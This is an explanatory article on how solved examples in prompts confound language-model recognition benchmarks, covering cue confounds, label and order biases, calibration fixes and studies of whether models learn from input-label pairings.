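# Examples in the prompt as a confound in tests of what language models recognise

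## What is a recognition benchmark, and why do its prompts contain examples?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It can write by picking continuations piece by piece. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, is a language model, and so are the models behind today's chatbots. The text a person gives the model is called the prompt. A prompt might consist of the question "Is this sentence sarcastic?", a sentence, and the word "Answer:". Whatever the model writes next counts as its answer.

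Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers, to measure what language models can do. In many benchmarks, the model must produce something, such as a translation or the result of a sum. In a recognition benchmark, it must say whether an item has a given property, or which of several items has it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) includes one such task, logical fallacy detection, in which the items are arguments and the property is a flaw in the reasoning. In other recognition benchmarks, the model must say whether it wrote a given text, whether a conversation is a test, or whether a sentence matches one of its own internal states. Researchers may read a high score on these as evidence that the model knows something about itself or its situation. The property under test is the one that the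 score is supposed to show the model can recognise.

A score means little until it is compared with a baseline, usually the chance level, which is the score that blind guessing earns on average. This is 50% on a yes-or-no test with equally many of each answer and 25% on a test with four options per item. Chance levels differ from task to task, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) notes, so the same raw score can be well above chance on one test and no better than guessing on another.

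Many recognition benchmarks also put solved examples in the prompt, before the item that the model has to judge. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its answer, such as the sentence "Lovely, the lift is broken again" followed by "yes". A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot, a prompt with k of them is k-shot, and "few-shot" means that k is small. A model does in-context learning when it uses material in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training has fixed). For example, it might read three English words, each with its French equivalent, and then supply the French for a fourth.

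### Where the practice came from

Few-shot prompting became standard after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task by training it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues disliked the need for so much data. They also worried that a large model trained on a narrow dataset would exploit accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark score would exaggerate its real ability. Instead, they drew examples at random from the task's training set and put them in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, as many as would fit. They listed a reduced risk of learning something too narrow among the advantages, so the worry about accidental regularities was part of the original case for few-shot prompting.

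They also ran zero-shot prompts, but thought these could be "unfairly hard". If asked only to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, a person would struggle as much as a model to know which columns to include. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* gives much the same reason for using five demonstrations with base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a benchmark on physics spectra, explicitly gives a second reason for including examples, which is that they make a score depend less on how skilfully the evaluator words the instructions.

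Demonstrations can raise or lower a score, depending on the model and how many are used. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models at six values of k, the number of demonstrations, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. The best k ranged from zero to eight. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 0.53 with no demonstrations and 0.86 with one, but fell to 0.55 with eight. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did best with none, at 0.91, and fell to 0.64 with two.

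### What demonstrations show a model

One reason prompts contain examples is to show the model what form the answer should take. In LAMBADA, for instance, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that it ends after one more word, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are good English. Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank sentences with solved examples in front, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% few-shot. (With a single example it dropped to 72.5%. The zero-shot prompt also had a different layout, so the gain can't be attributed to the examples alone.) This kind of help is mostly harmless because the form of an answer doesn't reveal its content. A model that has learned only to write "yes" or "no" will still score at the chance level.

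Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tried to measure how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from making answers scorable. They ran four models on nine classification datasets, with and without five randomly chosen demonstrations, and sorted the responses into three groups: those outside the permitted set of answers, those that gave a permitted answer in wording the scoring script would miss, and those the script could score. Some of the improvement came from responses that moved into the scorable group. The rest, which they call discrimination, was the net gain in correct answers among items that were scorable both times. Only this part concerns telling the classes apart. It was small and unstable, and on some datasets it was negative for every model. A plain instruction listing the permitted answers did about as well as the demonstrations.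 A jump from a poor zero-shot score to a good few-shot score may therefore show only that more of the answers can be scored.

Demonstrations also show how common each answer is. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026), a study of how well models spot certain concepts in business calls, sampled up to 100 examples at random while preserving the original class proportions. That is reasonable if the aim is to mimic real use, but it also puts the base rate in the prompt. If "no" is by far the more common answer in both the demonstrations and the test items, a model that always answers "no" will get more than half of the test items right without examining them.

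In preliminary runs for *CME-SpectrumBench*, models sometimes copied an answer from the examples instead of working out their own. The researchers therefore made sure that no test answer matched an earlier example's answer, so copying would always give a wrong answer. A yes-or-no recognition benchmark can't use this fix, because its answer set (the answers that appear in the examples) normally contains both "yes" and "no".

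Finally, demonstrations show what counts as a positive case. Brown and colleagues point out that people can often pick up a task from two examples of someone acting bravely and a request for a third. For a recognition benchmark, this is the most useful thing a demonstration can do, because words like "sarcastic" and "fallacy" have unclear boundaries and the example shows where the test's author sets them. But an example also has features other than the property being tested, and the model could take any feature that happens to accompany the property in all the positive demonstrations to be what the question is about.

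### The confound

A cue is any feature of the prompt or the item that helps to predict the expected answer. A cue is a confound if it could produce the score without the ability that the score is taken to show. A score on a recognition benchmark therefore supports the claim "the model recognises P" only if the model could not have reached it from what the prompt reveals.

Suppose an answerer cannot recognise the property P being tested, but can read the whole prompt and apply to each item any rule that the demonstrations suggest. Let R be the best score this answerer could expect. A model's score is evidence that it recognises P only to the extent that the score exceeds R by more than luck would explain. If there are no demonstrations, the answers are balanced and no features of the items give away the answer, R is the chance level. Demonstrations can raise R without changing the chance level,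 so a score well above chance may not be evidence that the model recognises P. A model whose score does not sufficiently exceed R may still recognise P.

A small sarcasm test makes the point concrete. Its prompt has four demonstrations.

| Sentence | Answer shown |
|---|---|
| Great, the printer has jammed again! | yes |
| The library opens at nine. | no |
| I just love waiting two hours for a bus! | yes |
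| My sister bought a blue coat. | no |

All four demonstrations in this test fit two rules: "say yes if the sentence is sarcastic" and "say yes if the sentence ends in an exclamation mark". Both sarcastic sentences end in an exclamation mark, and both of the others end in a full stop. The test is otherwise fairly careful, with balanced answers, a plain form, and sarcastic sentences that really are sarcastic. We could give the following items to two models, one that follows the sarcasm rule and one that follows the punctuation rule.

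| Test item | Model that detects sarcasm | Model that follows punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| What a treat, another tax form! (sarcastic) | yes | yes |
| Wonderful, rain on my only day off. (sarcastic) | yes | no |
| We won the final! (sincere) | no | yes |
| The train leaves from platform two. (sincere) | no | no |

Both models answer correctly on the tax form and the train, so adding more items like these would not tell the models apart. They differ only on the rainy day off and the won final. These are cue-conflict items, on which the cue and the property point to different answers. If the test sentences come from the same source as the demonstrations and share their punctuation habits, the test may contain hardly any cue-conflict items, and the model that relies on the cue will score about as well as the one that detects sarcasm.

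Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built experiments on this plan in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one experiment, the items were reviews, and the demonstrated answers fitted equally well with whether a review was positive or negative and with whether it ended in an exclamation mark or a period. They then tested the models only on reviews where the two features disagreed. Such tests are needed because the feature a model follows varies with the model and the cue, and can't be determined from the demonstrations alone.

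### Elicitation and teaching

A defender of few-shot testing could reply that nobody learns what sarcasm is from four sentences, so a model that does well after reading four must have had the ability already. On this view, the demonstrations serve as elicitation, the usual term for getting a model to show an ability it already has, as distinct from teaching it the task.

Research on training supports the idea behind this reply. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, analyse the distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching one in fine-tuning. In their example, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" might all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", depending on the task. The model can give any of them, and one example shows which is wanted. If a learner starts with m equally likely rules, its uncertainty is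 log₂ m bits, or three bits for eight rules. One example that fits only a single rule removes all of that uncertainty, even though a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. *Bits That Count* reports a matching experimental result, that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single training example is sometimes enough to elicit it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make a similar distinction using what they call accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget. Training that makes behaviours inside the set more reliable is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set creates a capability. All three works are about changing a model's weights, so they apply to prompts only by analogy, though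 the analogy seems fair.

Even if four demonstrations can only select a rule the model already had, this doesn't establish which rule they selected. Any model that can detect sarcasm can also detect an exclamation mark, and the four sentences fit both rules. The fact that so few examples were enough is a sign that the model drew on some existing ability, but that ability may not be the one under test. The zero-shot score doesn't help much either because, as Donoway and colleagues observe, a latent ability and an absent one can look the same from the outside until something brings the latent one out.

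Demonstrations may also teach a model new tasks. Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned tasks "from scratch" from its prompt or identified tasks it had seen in training. They suspected a spectrum, with unscrambling words closer to learning from scratch and translation closer to identifying a known task. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) later named the two ends task learning and task recognition.

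### What the score is for

An early version of the objection appeared on the forum LessWrong in January 2022, in the comments on a post by Crowley and rosiecam (2022), *A one-question Turing test for GPT-3*. The question was what food one would use to prop a book open, and why. GPT-3 did badly, with answers such as a banana because "It is very brown". Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter, then wrote a longer prompt, which introduced the exercise as a test of common sense and worked through two other odd questions first. GPT-3's output now included a sensible answer, a can of food, which is heavy and has a flat bottom. Kokotajlo tentatively concluded that GPT-3 had understood all along. Another commenter, A Ray, objected that the new prompt had confounded the comparison. Ray wrote that few-shot examples are a compact way to impose a structure on the output, which is very different from testing whether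 the model can grasp the context implicitly. Ray added that a longer prompt lets the model use more computation for an answer of the same length, and that it changes what sort of document the model is continuing. Both sides had only a handful of completions as evidence, but Ray's objection does not depend on them, because it concerns what one could conclude from a good answer to the longer prompt.

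Kokotajlo's prompt would have been right for another purpose. Whether a demonstration does harm depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Brown and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-3 to use a novel word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. That prompt rightly supplies everything the model needs to know about the word, because the claim is that the model can learn from its prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* used few-shot prompts with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations for fallacy detection. This is no problem if the claim is that a model can learn to sort arguments with that much help. But a score from such a prompt would be nearly useless as evidence that the model could already recognise fallacies, since the prompt itself teaches the subject.

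The sarcasm test can also be read in both ways. A high score supports "this model can learn a rule from four examples", whichever rule the model learned. It supports "this model can learn to detect sarcasm" only if the test has enough cue-conflict items to rule out the punctuation rule. Balancing the punctuation would not be enough to support "this model already knows sarcasm", because the demonstrations would still show the model two sentences that the author counts as sarcastic and two that the author does not.

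## How do the answers shown in the examples shape the model's answers?

The four demonstrations in the sarcasm test have the answers "yes", "no", "yes", "no". Even without the sentences, a model can pick up patterns from these answers that have nothing to do with sarcasm: answers are single lower-case words, only "yes" and "no" are used, each appears half the time, they alternate, and the last was "no".

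Suppose a model relied on the column alone and said "yes" at some rate q, whatever the item. If a share p of the test items call for "yes", its expected accuracy is

accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

On a yes-or-no test where half the items call for "yes", a model that relies only on the example answers and ignores the items can be expected to score 50%, however often it says "yes". If 80% of the items call for "yes", such a model gets 65% by saying "yes" three times out of four and 80% by always saying it. Real models usually use both the example answers and the item itself, so the example answers can also lower a score that would have been high.

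### Format and the answer set

Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, separated format from content in models that take sound as well as text. They gave six such models four tasks: transcribing speech, naming a speaker's emotion, naming a speaker's gender, and answering questions about recordings. Each task came with a format rule, such as writing the answer in capitals. The researchers then removed text from the prompts in stages. At first the prompt stated both the task and the format rule. Next they dropped the format rule, and finally the task description as well, which left only recordings and correctly formatted answers. (The question-answering task sat out the last stage, since nobody can answer a question they haven't been asked.)

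When the prompt stated all the instructions, a single demonstration raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 67% to 98% for the model BLSP-Emo and from 60% to 99% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Task performance hardly changed, even with eight demonstrations. Without the explicit formatting rule, every model's formatting got worse, so the demonstrations only partly replaced an instruction.

Piao and colleagues then shuffled the labels in the last stage for two of the models, so that each recording came with another recording's answer. Formatting did not get worse on any task. Emotion recognition stayed about as accurate as before, and gender recognition fell only for Qwen2.5-Omni when it was given more demonstrations, but transcription got noticeably worse. They attribute the difference to the size of the answer set. A model can learn the four emotions or two genders from the answers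 alone, but it can only tell that an answer is a transcript if the answer matches its recording.

In a second experiment, Piao and colleagues blocked the models' attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of its prompt) to either the example recordings or the example answers. When the answers were blocked, accuracy on emotion and gender fell to nearly zero. Guessing between two genders should give about 50%, so the models had most likely stopped giving valid answers, and the result doesn't show that they couldn't hear the speaker. Blocking the recordings reduced accuracy less on these two tasks, except on gender in Qwen2.5-Omni, where accuracy also collapsed.

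Text models depend on the answer set in a similar way. In *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024) tested ten of them with four demonstrations per prompt. When the demonstrations had wrong answers from the correct answer set, nine of the models lost at most 6 points and Llama-2-70B lost 18.6. When the answers were random words, scores fell almost to zero for all but one model. Responses were still marked against the original answers, so a model that answered with the random words got no credit even if it had recognised the input. These results show that models take the permitted answers from the demonstrations, though whether they learn the link between inputs and labels is a separate question.

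### Frequent answers and recent answers

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) is the classic account of how the answers in the examples bias a model. The researchers worked mainly with GPT-3, and one of their tasks was to label film reviews as positive or negative. When one label was more common among the four examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 strongly favoured it. They call this majority label bias. They also found a recency bias, which could be the stronger of the two. After three positive reviews and then one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

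GPT-3 had a third bias, unrelated to the demonstrations, towards answer words that were common in its training text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Majority label bias helps explain why one demonstration can be worse than none. A one-shot prompt always has a skewed set of labels because it shows only one answer. On the 14-topic test, the same small GPT-3 fell from 36.0% zero-shot to 25.9% with one demonstration, and Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model repeating the only answer in the prompt. *Delta-KNN* (2025) reports a similar drop in a study of Alzheimer's detection and suggests that skewed labels may be the cause there too.

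The biases usually amount to a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave nearly every review too high a probability of being positive, so the usual cutoff of 0.5 produced many false positives. With a cutoff of 0.68, it would have been right 94% of the time, so its accuracy at 0.5 understated how well it could tell positive reviews from negative ones.

Zhao and colleagues found a way to estimate the shift without any labelled data, which they call contextual calibration:

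1. Keep the prompt as it is, but replace the test item with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability the model gives to each answer. In their example, which had two demonstrations, it gave 0.618 to "Positive" and so 0.382 to "Negative". An unbiased model would have given 0.5 to each.
3. For each real test item, divide the probability of each answer by the probability recorded for that answer in step 2.
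4. Take the answer with the larger result.

Say a review gets 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative". Without calibration the answer is "Positive". With it, the two numbers become 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10, so the answer is "Negative". For two answers, the procedure simply moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.618. In matrix form, it multiplies the vector of probabilities by W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹, where p_cf holds the probabilities for the content-free input. (In their experiments they averaged p_cf over three such inputs, one of them an empty string.)

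The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, it raised the small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was already at 95.6% and did not improve.

### The order of the demonstrations

If recent answers count for more, the order of the demonstrations must matter, and in these early models it had a large effect. Zhao and colleagues raised the small GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% by reordering the same four film reviews. With only two reviews in the prompt, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

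Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four balanced reviews on models of different sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. An order that worked well for one model could fail for another. For example, the same order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Most of the failing prompts made the model give one answer far too often, which fits the account of Zhao and colleagues. But contextual calibration raised the scores without removing the differences between orders, so a shared shift can't fully explain those differences.

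Increasing model size helped on only some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on the film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When Lu and colleagues asked it whether sentences were subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Newer models are less sensitive to the order of the examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 of them, up to 27 billion parameters and including OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Reordering the demonstrations made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points, nearly as much as replacing them with different ones (2.3 points). Variation of that size is small beside a score of 90%, but it would matter a lot for a score of 53% on a yes-or-no test.

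It may also understate the problem for recognition benchmarks. The classification tasks that Li and colleagues used had between four and 14 possible answers, and every prompt had at least eight demonstrations. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, reports that order matters most with two possible answers and few demonstrations, a common design for recognition benchmarks. In that study, the effect of order faded as demonstrations were added. But *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that for reasoning tasks whose demonstrations include worked reasoning, order mattered more as demonstrations were added.

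### A skewed prompt in a current use

Many researchers now use a language model to judge other models' output. The judge compares an answer with a reference answer and decides whether they match, which makes this a recognition task. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, held the answers fixed and varied the labels on the four examples in the judge's prompt. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, assessed answers to questions about videos. People had checked 200 of the answers from each of two datasets. On the first dataset they accepted 113 and rejected 87, and the judge's verdicts compare with theirs as follows.

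| Labels on the four demonstrations | "Yes" to the 113 good answers | "Yes" to the 87 bad answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 73% | 38% | 68.5% |
| Two of each (first set) | 63% | 46% | 59.0% |
| Two of each (second set) | 68% | 38% | 65.5% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 94% | 76% | 63.5% |

The judge's agreement with people barely changes, because the extra correct acceptances roughly cancel out the extra wrong ones. But a test made up only of good answers would have shown the judge improving from around 70% to 94%. The answers shown in the examples can thus make a model seem better at recognising good answers when it is only saying "yes" more often. Any benchmark that reports how often a model says "yes" to positive cases, but not to negative ones, is open to this error.

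The skew towards "no" barely changed the judge's answers. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so demonstrations skewed that way influenced it more than those skewed towards "no". They did not measure this directly, and they had only one set of demonstrations skewed each way. The "yes" set also had a different mix of question types. The direction of the effect seems credible because the effect was large and appeared in both datasets, but the asymmetry needs more testing.

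### Balanced prompts can fail too

Using equally many demonstrations of each answer may not prevent a bias towards one answer, as Guo and Yuan (2026) show in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. They tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on balanced prompts with 20 different pairs of answer words. When the words were "yes" and "no" and eight demonstrations alternated between them, two of the models, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, answered "yes" to all 200 test items. On a balanced test, both would have scored 50%, the score expected from guessing.

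The choice of label words greatly affected the models' answers. For some label pairs, Guo and Yuan kept the same film reviews and changed only the labels. With "strong" for positive and "weak" for negative, all five models gave both answers in sensible proportions. With "kind" and "cruel", four of the five answered "kind" at least 99% of the time. The order of the demonstrations also mattered for some pairs. With "ancient" and "modern", three models nearly always answered "ancient" when the labels alternated, but all five answered "modern" more often when the demonstrations were grouped by label.

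To see whether the models could still tell the items apart, Guo and Yuan looked at the log-odds of the two answers, log(P(first) / P(second)), for each item. The model prefers the first answer whenever this is above zero. Suppose four items have log-odds of 4.0, 3.5, 2.0 and 1.5. The model gives the first answer every time, although it separates the items into two clear groups. Subtracting the average, 2.75, leaves 1.25, 0.75, −0.75 and −1.25, and now each group gets its own answer. This correction, called batch calibration, restored accuracy in 36 of 45 collapsed cases with eight demonstrations. Contextual calibration repaired only 16. In most of the 45 cases, then, the models had information about the right answer that their responses didn't show. (Batch calibration needs all the test items at once, and a badly unbalanced set of items would mislead it, so it's more useful for diagnosis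 than as a way to fix scores.)

### When every demonstration has the same answer

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested the most extreme imbalance, in which every demonstration has the same label. Liu used six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, a model read a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and had to answer "dog" or "cat". Each prompt had eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", and ended with a description of a dog. A response counted as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

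| Model | Accuracy, all eight labelled "cat" | Accuracy, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Without any demonstrations, the Pythia and Llama models and Qwen3-8B got 90–100% right, so the task was not too hard for them. The effect also extended beyond dogs and cats. When Liu tested three of the models on sentiment, temperature and size, the gap between balanced and one-label prompts was at least 64 points. In a version with four animals to choose from, accuracy fell from 78–92% to 0%.

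Liu's scores of zero cover only the dog descriptions, since a model that always says "cat" gets the cat descriptions right automatically. On an ordinary test with equal numbers of dog and cat descriptions, the same behaviour would score 50%, and a researcher might conclude that the model can't tell dogs from cats.

Liu also varied the number of "cat" labels. Qwen3-8B still got 42% of the dogs right when seven of the eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", but none when all eight were. The decline was smoother in Pythia-1B, so the sudden drop at the end may be specific to Qwen3-8B.

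The position of the correctly labelled example also mattered. Placing one correctly labelled dog last, just before the test item, raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while placing the same example first had no effect. Liu recommends ending prompts with a correctly labelled example as a defence. But the test items were all dogs, so a model that repeated the latest answer would also have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had gone back to reading the descriptions.

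Even carefully alternating the labels in the examples can skew a model's answers. In Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, strictly alternating between "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy by 72 to 81 points compared with shuffling the labels. Liu attributes this to the regular pattern. Such a pattern may also have contributed to the unbroken run of "yes" that Guo and Yuan saw, because their alternating prompts started with the positive label and ended with the negative one, so "yes" was next in the sequence.

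### Nonsense labels

Liu accepts that eight examples ending in "cat" are strong evidence that the answer is always "cat", and therefore tested prompts with no single word to copy. Each example in these prompts had one of five nonsense labels (foo, bar, vex, nit or orb). Four models put 42–67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the answers in the examples as the only ones allowed.

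In the four-animal version, Liu also tried prompts whose labels included "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog". Pythia-1B gave "dog" a probability of only 0.035, but Llama-3.2-1B still gave it 0.35 and Qwen3-8B 0.41. Two of the three models could evidently give an answer missing from the examples when it was of the same kind as the answers shown. The nonsense condition shows that models will stop using meaningful answers when none of the examples use them, as most people would with the same prompt.

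Liu also argues that the effect is more than a shift that contextual calibration can remove. Calibration raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the dogs from 0% to 60%, and Liu treats the missing 40 points as an effect that calibration can't correct. But the same model scored only 56% with balanced demonstrations in the main experiment, so calibration seems to have undone most of the damage on this task. A negation task is better evidence for Liu's view, since accuracy stayed at 0% after calibration.

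### Where the right answer goes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally. Liu used activation patching to find the layers responsible for the effect. Liu gave Pythia-1B the same dog description twice, once after balanced demonstrations and once after eight "cat" labels. Liu saved the activations from the balanced run, then repeated the "cat" run, overwriting the activations at chosen layers with the saved ones. If the model now favours "dog", the overwritten activations carried the difference between the two prompts.

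Overwriting the attention output at three particular layers of the model's 16 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it had with balanced demonstrations. On average, overwriting three layers closed only 18% of the gap, so the effect depends on a few specific layers.

Liu then used a method called the logit lens to see what Llama-3.2-1B would have answered if it had stopped partway. The method takes the activations of an earlier layer and turns them into word probabilities using the model's final step. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" was more probable than "cat" on nearly every item, even after eight "cat" labels, but by layer 14 this was no longer true for any item. Liu interprets this to mean that the model works out the correct answer and later layers override it.

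The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. All the scored items were dogs, so middle layers that favoured the word "dog" for every input would have produced the same near-perfect reading. Liu points out that the comparison with balanced prompts controls for biases in the method, but Liu found about 100% with both kinds of prompt, as a constant preference for "dog" would also produce. Finding the same pattern on cat descriptions after eight "dog" labels would settle the question.

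Demonstrations can hide what a model recognises, and the evidence for this isn't limited to the middle layers. Several of Liu's models scored at least 90% with no demonstrations and close to zero with eight bad ones. Guo and Yuan recovered correct answers from models that had given the same response to nearly every item. A few-shot score at chance is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model answers "no" to every question about its own internal states, for example, a researcher should check the labels in the prompt before concluding that the model can't detect those states.

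### Chat formatting

It is unclear how far this applies to the models people actually use, because most of the large effects come from small or old base models. Liu also tested two instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions. When these models were given the same raw text as the base models, the gaps between balanced and one-label prompts were 52 to 87 points. Liu then put the prompts into chat format, which marks off the user's message from the model's reply. The gap in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shrank to 18 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better after eight identical labels than after balanced ones. Liu suspects that the chat format changes the model's output probabilities in ways that interact unpredictably with the labels. Because Liu tested only two instruction-tuned models, neither of them large, the results show little more than that chat formatting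 can change the size and even the direction of the effect.

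## Do models learn the tested property from the examples, or some other rule?

In the sarcasm test, the useful information is in how the sentences are paired with the answers "yes" and "no". A model that ignores this pairing can't learn either the punctuation rule or the sarcasm rule from the four sentences. It can only recognise that the task resembles sarcasm detection and use what it learned in training. A model that uses the pairing could learn any rule that fits the examples. The confound therefore depends largely on whether models use the pairing, which researchers have disagreed about since 2022.

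### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) began the dispute with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3, on 26 datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and question answering. They tested each model with no demonstrations, with correctly labelled demonstrations (usually 16), and with the same demonstrations but every label replaced by one picked at random from the possible answers.

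Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Demonstrations with correct labels had usually raised scores by much more than that compared with no demonstrations, so most of their benefit did not depend on the labels being right.

If there are two possible answers, about half of the random labels will be correct. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations. On classification, its performance dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations.

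Other changes lowered performance more. When the researchers replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, most of the models they tried scored 3 to 16 points lower. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models had to predict the label directly. The researchers concluded that examples help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out.

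A model that ignores the pairing can't learn the exclamation-mark rule, so this result would be good for recognition benchmarks if it held in general. But it is an average over mostly familiar tasks, and GPT-3 was tested on only six of the 26 datasets. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) looked more closely at the same experiments and found that labels did matter in some settings.

### Reversed labels

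A harsher test is to reverse every label, so that positive reviews are marked "negative" and vice versa, and then score the model against the true answers. A model whose accuracy is a with correct labels will still score a if it ignores the reversal, and 1 − a if it follows the reversal perfectly. For a good model, 1 − a is well below chance.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports this test on five families of models. Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels were reversed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the larger models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that always followed the reversed labels would have scored 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 followed them most of the time, against the ordinary meanings of the words. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing but not clearly below it.

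Training a model to follow instructions made it less likely to reverse its answers when the labels in the examples were reversed. With all the labels reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, did no worse than guessing. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning apparently made the model rely more on both the pairing of examples with labels and the labels' usual meanings, but the increase was larger for the meanings.

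*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that reversing the labels usually made performance significantly worse when the model had done better than guessing with correct labels. The finding of Min and colleagues therefore seems to hold for some models and tasks, but it doesn't support the general claim that the pairing of inputs with labels is unimportant.

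### Recalling a task and learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* offers a way to reconcile these results. It separates task recognition, in which a model works out from the demonstrations which familiar task it faces, from task learning, in which it learns a new link between inputs and labels. Under pure task recognition, the pairing makes no difference:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

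Here x is the test input, y is its answer, and the xᵢ and yᵢ are the example inputs and their labels. The left side pairs each example input with its label, while the right side has the same inputs and labels without the pairing. If the two sides are equal, the model gains nothing from the pairing.

The experiments used 16 classification datasets and three families of models, with three kinds of demonstration:

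- Correct labels allow both task recognition and task learning.
- Random labels from the usual answer set leave only task recognition.
- Arbitrary labels, such as numbers, leave only task learning. The researchers also removed any wording that described the task, and reassigned the numbers for each prompt because "0" tended to suggest "negative".

With random labels, even small models scored above chance. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. Larger models and more demonstrations didn't improve these scores much. Scores with arbitrary labels started lower but rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above the random-label results. So a small model with few demonstrations mostly recalls a task, while a large one with many can also learn from the input-label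 pairs.

A model that links "1" to positive reviews and "0" to negative ones has only learned new names for a distinction it could probably already make. The researchers acknowledge that such learning could be an advanced form of task recognition. Arbitrary labels prevent a model from relying on the meaning of the answer words, but they don't show which feature of the inputs the model has linked to each label. In the sarcasm test, a model could link "foo" to exclamation marks as easily as to sarcasm.

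### Evidence from newer models

More recent evidence comes largely from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) ran a similar test with shuffled labels in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They tested Qwen3-VL, a family of models with 2 to 235 billion parameters, on simple pictures of coloured shapes and similar objects.

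The largest model scored 81.1% with no demonstrations and 57.5% with 32 shuffled ones. The smallest went from 63.7% to 63.4%. The drop grew with model size, as expected from the older work on text. The largest model's drop is another case of demonstrations hiding an ability that the model shows without them.

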